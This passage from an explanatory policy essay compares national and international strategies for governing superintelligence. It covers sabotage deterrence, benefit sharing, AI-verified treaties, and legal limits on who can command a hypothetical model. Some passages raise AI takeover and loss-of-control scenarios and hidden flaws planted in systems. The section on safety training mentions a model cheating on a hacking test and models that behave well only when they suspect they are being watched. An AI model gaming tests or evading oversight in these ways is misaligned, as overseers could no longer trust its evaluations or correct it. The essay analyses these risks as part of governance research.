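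The threat may also not be credible. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Others say that a determined country has little to lose by continuing, because it would lose the project whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since the country would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods. They think few states would continue despite strong resistance.

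Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Wildeford and Delaney have objected that AI sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that the victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can delay a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur. But a victim that can't identify the saboteur might blame the wrong country.

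Constant sabotage is not a good outcome even if it prevents domination. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a single encounter between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation produces the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also spread out and defend its data centers, keep up in AI, improve its intelligence on other countries' programs and prepare its infrastructure for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the American AI industry more resilient without trying to win the race or slow it.

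A government can begin this work alone, and it would help even if superintelligence were far away. But resilience and deterrence by sabotage require opposite policies. Under MAIM, data centers should stay vulnerable and visible. Delaney says MAIM's supporters might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see what American projects were doing. Weak security would also let China, criminals or terrorists steal the models.

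Mazarr's approach fits a slow, uneven transition better than a sudden one. If superintelligence appeared within a few months, better-protected data centers would not reassure a rival, which might take them as a sign that it had to attack soon. People who agree about the technology can still choose differently, because the choice also depends on how bad they think a nuclear war would be compared with losing control of AI, and on how much they think an American or Chinese victory would differ from a shared future.

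### Sharing the benefits

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rivals might agree to let the leading country or company keep its lead if it credibly promised to share power and benefits afterward. Its developers could then use some of that lead to work on safety without fearing that someone would overtake them.

The best time to make this bargain is before either side knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of getting everything and China has a 20% chance. They could instead agree to divide the benefits 80–20 whoever wins. If superintelligence makes the world extremely rich, the first fifth of the benefits should matter much more than the last. We can represent this simply by valuing a share s at √s.

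| | Value of racing | Value of the guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | √0.80 = 0.89 |
| China | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | √0.20 = 0.45 |

The United States and China both do better with the agreement to share. Once the United States has won, though, sharing would reduce the value of its position from 1 to 0.89. It would gain nothing in return unless China could still punish it or the United States still needed China's cooperation. The agreement would also fail if either government cared more about beating the other than about wealth.

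A promise made today may therefore be worthless once one country has won the race. Delaney suggests that the United States could write the promise into the instructions that govern its AI. The system would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. This rule would be harder to break than a politician's promise, but American leaders may not want to give up that much control. China would also have to check that the system followed the published instructions and that no other system was running in secret.

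A dominant country might leave its rivals alone out of self-interest. Delaney distinguishes being able to defeat them from being able to do so with negligible losses. If even a few Chinese missiles might survive, or trade with China were valuable enough, the United States could decide that conquest wasn't worthwhile. China couldn't rely on that, since the losses from conquest might keep shrinking.

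### Owning part of the winner

Joint ownership could give foreigners a claim on the benefits without a treaty. In 2025, Bostrom proposed a model called Open Global Investment, in which private companies would develop advanced AI under stronger rules on how they are run, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The model would build on existing company law, so a country with a leading developer could start quickly.

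Ownership might also reduce the pressure to race. Suppose Chinese investors owned part of the leading American company, and this lowered enmity from 1 to 0.75. In the two-team race model, where the safety level a lead allows is the lead divided by enmity, a lead of 0.3 would then allow a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Nobody knows whether owning shares would change Beijing's attitude that much, and a government that fears for its survival may not care much about dividends.

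Shares give their owners a right to profits but little protection from force. The company's home government could seize the shares, ban foreign investors on security grounds, or take over the project. Today other countries could retaliate with sanctions or lawsuits, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore both. Poorer countries might also be unable to buy enough shares to matter, unless companies or richer governments gave them some. Open ownership would work best during a gradual transition, while the leader still needs investors and foreign customers.

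### Agreements made with AI help

AI might help rivals reach agreements they can't manage today. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI systems that find deals both sides would accept, and AI inspectors that report violations without revealing other secrets. Two countries could verifiably program their automated militaries to obey a treaty, or leave enforcement to independent "treaty bots".

Drafting is already one of the quicker parts of making a treaty, so using AI to speed it up would help less than it seems. Leaders would still need time to understand the terms, and legislatures would still have to approve them. AI advice would help most if governments had used and tested it before the crisis.

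Each side would also have to trust that the AI reported honestly and that the other side hadn't secretly altered it. This is especially difficult when only one side has superintelligence, because the follower's best experts and AI tools might be unable to detect a trick. The leader might have doubts too. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden flaws in American systems, or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop Washington from trusting its own AI with military decisions.

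The two countries could reduce this problem by jointly building an inspection system while their abilities were still close. It could be fairly simple, such as an older model that compares chip records with power use, and both countries could keep copies of it to check for changes. However, it might not be able to analyze what a much smarter system was doing.

A treaty that enforces itself also needs a way to end. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could keep a treaty in force indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it. An expiry date would avoid this, though it would give both sides a reason to prepare for the treaty's end.

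### Who gives the orders at home?

If the leader still controls its system, domestic law may matter more than ever. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical American model, becomes superintelligent while its developer is using it internally. A law would have to specify whether the chief executive, the board or the president could give Heron orders, and which orders Heron must refuse.

Even dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army or civil service might never refuse. AI researchers can influence their companies by threatening to leave, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize it on its own, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have power.

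Their example of the problem is an AI system that must obey both the president and the Constitution. If the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional, how sure must the system be before it refuses? If it refuses only when it is nearly certain, it could assist a coup that has a plausible legal argument. If it refuses too readily, it would be deciding constitutional questions that belong to judges.

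Congress could avoid leaving that judgment entirely to either the president or the machine. It could require a judge's approval before anyone used Heron against domestic opponents, to monitor large groups, or to change its own chain of command. Heron would record every instruction in a log that the person in charge couldn't erase and that members of both parties could inspect. Engineers from outside the company would have to check that Heron followed these rules, since a legal limit offers little protection if the president or the developer can secretly remove it.

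The courts and Congress would need AI advisers as capable as the president's. Otherwise, the president could present an AI-prepared plan that no judge or legislator could evaluate. Many officials are not ready even for ordinary AI. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

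Checks also have to be fast, or officials may bypass them in an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought the first country with human-level AI would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying it out would have meant bypassing the US government's usual processes. A judge who can rule within an hour is therefore a better safeguard than a committee that meets next month.

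These rules are much easier to pass now. Hardly anyone in the United States wants an unknown person to gain complete control of the government, but once the likely winners are known, they and their supporters will have more reason to oppose the rules.

Foreigners would have little protection under the leading country's laws. They can't vote there, and the US Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. Congress could still forbid anyone to use Heron to overthrow a foreign government, attack its nuclear forces or manipulate its elections, and could let allied experts check that Heron obeyed. Congress could repeal the law later, but foreigners would be safer than if one person could give Heron any order.

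### If the system is misaligned

These arrangements all fail if the superintelligence is misaligned and can overpower its developer. Delaney points out that, for China, an American superintelligence that escapes control is no better than one that serves Washington.

National and international rules still matter if people discover the problem before the system can stop them from switching it off. A less capable system might do enormous damage without being able to dominate the world. Domestic law could authorize an immediate shutdown, and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help the two governments find copies in other countries and avoid mistaking the system's actions for an attack by each other. This would require the government of the country where the system originated to admit quickly that it had lost control.

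## Which facts would change the priority?

The priority could depend more on how hard alignment is than on when superintelligence arrives. The size of the American lead also matters, mainly for rules that would cause long delays.

### How researchers compare the strategies

One published comparison evaluates three strategies under different assumptions about how hard alignment is and how many years remain until AI can do any job a person could do remotely. Under "cooperative development", governments regulate developers through national law and international agreements, while careful developers build defenses such as better cybersecurity. Under "strategic advantage", the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development and tries to win the race. A "global moratorium" stops or greatly slows the most advanced AI work everywhere.

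| Alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with tougher oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

These entries assume someone who starts with no preference and thinks all three strategies are possible. If only a year or so remains, the comparison leans toward a moratorium even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

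The comparison gives a reason to prefer national safety rules to a national race. A government that starts with safety rules can later tighten them into a moratorium, while one that starts by racing will struggle to regain its rivals' trust. The comparison doesn't settle whether national or global measures should come first, because cooperative development combines both.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four futures. They rate a worldwide halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for permanent authoritarian rule. They rate a US government project to win the race as high-risk for all of these except misuse. Light regulation like today's is high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other is high-risk for war. They recommend building an "off switch", the legal and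 technical means to stop dangerous projects worldwide, even before governments agree that they need to use it.

The ratings reflect their belief that people will lose control of any superintelligence built soon. Someone more optimistic about alignment would rate the national project higher, but would still have to worry about war and a seizure of power.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends choosing plans that depend on the fewest conditions, and argues that the off switch does best by this standard. But the number of conditions matters less than how likely each one is. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for the national project. If the project had an independent 70% chance of meeting each one, it would have about an 8% chance of success. A halt that depended only on an agreement between the US and China would be less likely to succeed if the chance of reaching that agreement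 were 5%.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders plans by how much political will they need:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives researchers about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B relies on the US government to secure one to three years.
- Plan C uses the two to nine months by which a leading company is ahead.
- Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that is otherwise not very interested.
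- Plan E, added for completeness, has almost nobody working on the problem.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but still advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D. This advice favors the staff and leaders of AI companies rather than national standards or global mechanisms, because Greenblatt thinks governments will probably not do enough.

In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China pause together and then resume slowly, with each able to see the other's research. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project as saying it would prefer a complete stop if the deal were stable and somewhat more capable AI did little to help safety research. It prefers slow progress because it expects that a stop could collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*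 explains that the plan doesn't start with American rules alone because officials in the scenario believe China would carry on if the United States slowed down by itself.

In all these comparisons, plans that give people more time for safety work carry less risk of losing control but are harder to bring about. Barnett and Scher disagree with Greenblatt mostly about how to respond to this. They want to make the hard option possible, while Greenblatt wants to improve the likely ones.

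### How much time is left?

Forecasts made in late 2026 range from months to decades. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

Two weeks later, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel also interviewed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that month. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) includes Christiano's forecast.

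| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
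| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

OpenAI is trying to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target, not a forecast, and the company has commercial reasons to choose an ambitious one.

The forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest because they describe different events. An automated researcher, for example, might arrive years before AI can do every job. The forecasts are also not independent, so they could all share the same mistake. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's plan, for help with the essay, and interviewed three of the other forecasters in the table or their close colleagues.

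Forecasts are also changing quickly. In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. By November it had moved to 2027. A government that based its priority on the latest forecast might have to change it twice a year.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties could begin in mid-2028 at the earliest, and a treaty negotiated at the pace of the 1972 missile defense agreement would take effect in late 2029. National law has its clearest advantage if superintelligence arrives between those dates. If Christiano's one-in-three scenario happens, both would be too late, and governments would have to rely on emergency orders, the incident channel and whatever the companies were already doing. If Erdil's median is right, there is time for both and for correcting mistakes in either.

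### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

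The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it, and calculates that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Even with unusual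 access, it was hard to tell whether a company had reached its own threshold. A law or treaty that used a similar threshold would have the same problem.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the lab had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These statements may be compatible, since the second article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and AI can do that without greatly increasing the overall pace.

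Epoch AI's tests suggest that AI is still a poor independent researcher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best model scored 65% on average across 11 tasks from Epoch's own work.

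Patel expects such weaknesses to matter less than they seem. AI has solved famous mathematical problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions, and AI companies mainly want methods that measurably work, whether or not anyone understands why. Persistent trial and error could therefore go further in AI research than in mathematics. Epoch's experiment counts against this, because the models had a measurable goal and still fell far short. However, the experiment tested only one technique.

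Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that an intelligence explosion would follow automation. An explosion would require better AI to keep finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, many times over, before the gains run out. In the extreme case, ten years of progress would take six months.

The two bodies of evidence are fairly consistent. AI is probably speeding up research that people direct, but it can't yet replace those people. For a government, the important question is whether the pace of progress at Anthropic, which has doubled, will quadruple. If it does, six years' worth of progress at the old pace would happen before a rule that takes 18 months to start came into effect.

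### How large is the American lead?

The public evidence on the gap between the United States and China is thin. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 performed about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so this lag is a rough guide to the national gap. Estimates by Scher and colleagues and by McGuire are roughly similar, ranging from six months to a year.

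But cybersecurity is only one skill, and comparing released models leaves out whatever each country's developers are keeping private. The US government's testing center could provide a better measure, but officials told it to stop publishing its model reviews.

Faster research changes how long a national rule can delay American developers before they lose their lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead at the old pace of progress. If AI doubles the speed of research in both countries, China needs only three months to reach the point where America is now. A rule that delayed American developers by four months would then lose them the lead, although they would have stayed ahead at the old pace. If only American research doubles in speed, the gap after a year is 18 months of Chinese work, and the same rule would leave America well ahead. Whether Chinese developers are getting the same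 help from AI therefore matters as much as the size of the gap, but METR studied only Anthropic.

The effect of America's lead on diplomacy is less clear than its effect on national rules. The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it is behind, and thinks a treaty would be harder to get if America lost its lead. McGuire notes that rivals have also accepted limits when they were roughly equal. A shrinking lead would therefore weaken the argument for acting alone, but not necessarily the argument for an agreement.

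### Does safety training carry over to new situations?

Minimum national safety standards are worth much more if developers can train a model to behave well in situations they did not foresee. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's hacking test suggests that training can correct a known kind of cheating, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if it had a chance to misbehave in a different way.

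Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, as the pre-release Claude model usually did. Its training might have given it good aims, or might only have taught it to behave well when it thinks it is being watched.

A more informative experiment would train a model on one kind of dilemma and test it on very different ones that it believed were ordinary work. If increasingly capable models kept passing, regulators would have a reason to trust a safety floor. If bad behavior kept returning in new settings, the case for a halt would be stronger.

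For now, people draw opposite conclusions from the same model behavior. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, disagree about how much it matters that current models mostly seem nice. Christiano thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers move as fast as they can, and wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. His position and Greenblatt's estimates both depend on the assumption that more time would help. Barnett and Scher think the necessary research may take decades, which is longer than any national delay could last.

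### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how these facts affect the choice. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a given amount of effort would produce a 50% chance of a national rule that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10%. The expected benefit is

0.50 × 10% = 5%.

The same effort spent on diplomacy would produce a 5% chance of an agreement that cuts the risk by 60%:

0.05 × 60% = 3%.

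The national rule is the better choice here. The two are equal when the chance of an agreement is 5 ÷ 60, or 8.3%. (Each percentage is a share of the risk that would otherwise exist. If that risk were 20%, a 5% cut would reduce it to 19%.)

Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of an agreement is 5% or 10%, yet that difference reverses the answer. The other assumptions matter too:

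| Change to the example | Benefit of working on the national rule | Chance of agreement needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8.3% |
| Alignment is manageable, so the rule cuts risk by 30% | 15% | 25% |
| Alignment is very hard, so the rule cuts risk by 2% | 1% | 1.7% |
| The rule makes an agreement 4 percentage points more likely | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| The rule makes an agreement 4 percentage points less likely | 3.8% | 6.3% |
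| The rule has a 10% chance of losing the lead | 3% | 5% |
| The rule has a 25% chance of losing the lead | 0% | Any chance at all |

A national rule could make an agreement more likely by giving inspectors records and American negotiators something to offer. The extra benefit is the four points times the agreement's 60%, or 2.4%, which makes the total 0.50 × (10% + 2.4%) = 6.2%. But some national measures, such as tighter chip controls, antagonize China and could make an agreement less likely. Patel's summary of the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil warns against antagonizing China if a global treaty will be necessary.

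The rows on the lead assume that if the rule lets a less careful foreign developer win, the risk rises by 30% instead of falling by 10%. If the chance of this is 10%, the rule's benefit is 0.50 × (0.90 × 10% − 0.10 × 30%) = 3%, the same as the agreement's. This is the danger in the race model, and it applies mainly to rules that cause long delays.

The longer a measure takes, the less it is worth, because superintelligence may arrive first. If an agreement would take until about 2029, then on Erdil's estimate there is an 80% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived by then, so the agreement is worth 2.4% instead of 3%. If Kokotajlo's "over 50%" means a 60% chance of arrival, the agreement is worth only 1.2%. Their disagreement about timelines therefore changes the agreement's value by a factor of two, while moving from the example's pessimistic view of alignment to its optimistic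 one changes the national rule's value by a factor of 15.

### What one more unit of effort changes

The example is about what a block of effort would achieve from scratch. Real advisers join work that others have begun, so they should compare how much difference their own effort would make.

Suppose a national bill would cut risk by 10% and has a 50% chance of passing, which one more adviser would raise to 51%. By working on the bill, the adviser cuts expected risk by 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%. Suppose an international agreement would cut risk by 60% but has only a 1% chance, because hardly anyone is working on it, and the same adviser would raise that to 1.5%. By working on the agreement, the adviser cuts expected risk by 0.005 × 60% = 0.3%. The adviser therefore does three times as much good by working on the agreement, even though the bill has a much larger expected effect before the adviser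 arrives (5% against 0.6%).

If an agreement depends entirely on two presidents who aren't listening, another adviser won't make it more likely, however valuable the agreement would be. Effort may still prove useful later, as the IAEA's work on its guidelines did after Chernobyl.

This may explain why Greenblatt considers international cooperation the safest plan but still advises most people to work on something else. It also means that two people could agree on every fact in the table above and correctly choose different work.

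### Why different people may choose differently

A small country without a frontier developer can regulate the models sold in its market, but developers might stop selling there. Suppose it has a 90% chance of passing a law that cuts global risk by 0.1%, for an expected benefit of 0.09%. If its diplomats could instead raise the chance of a global agreement by 0.2 percentage points, and that agreement would cut risk by 60%, the expected benefit would be 0.12%. Such a country might offer a neutral site for inspections, train evaluators, or bring other governments together. The Netherlands is an exception because it also has power over ASML's exports.

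A US legislator is in almost the opposite position, because members of Congress can write and vote on laws that bind several of the leading developers, but the president conducts negotiations with China. A committee member who raised a bill's chances by five percentage points would add 0.5% in the example. To do as much good through diplomacy, the member would have to raise the chance of an agreement by more than 0.8 points. The member could still help diplomacy by funding verification research or writing a law that becomes stricter if China adopts equivalent limits.

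Researchers don't have to decide which approach a government should put first. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, and answering several of the most important would help under more than one strategy. For example, both a national regulator and an international inspectorate could use better ways to monitor known data centers. An alignment researcher might make a safety floor more effective. An engineer who found a reliable way to check a data center without exposing its secrets might do more to make an agreement likely than another diplomat could. Greenblatt's advice may be the most relevant for people who work at a frontier developer, since they can improve the safety work on the next model without waiting for Congress or Beijing to act.
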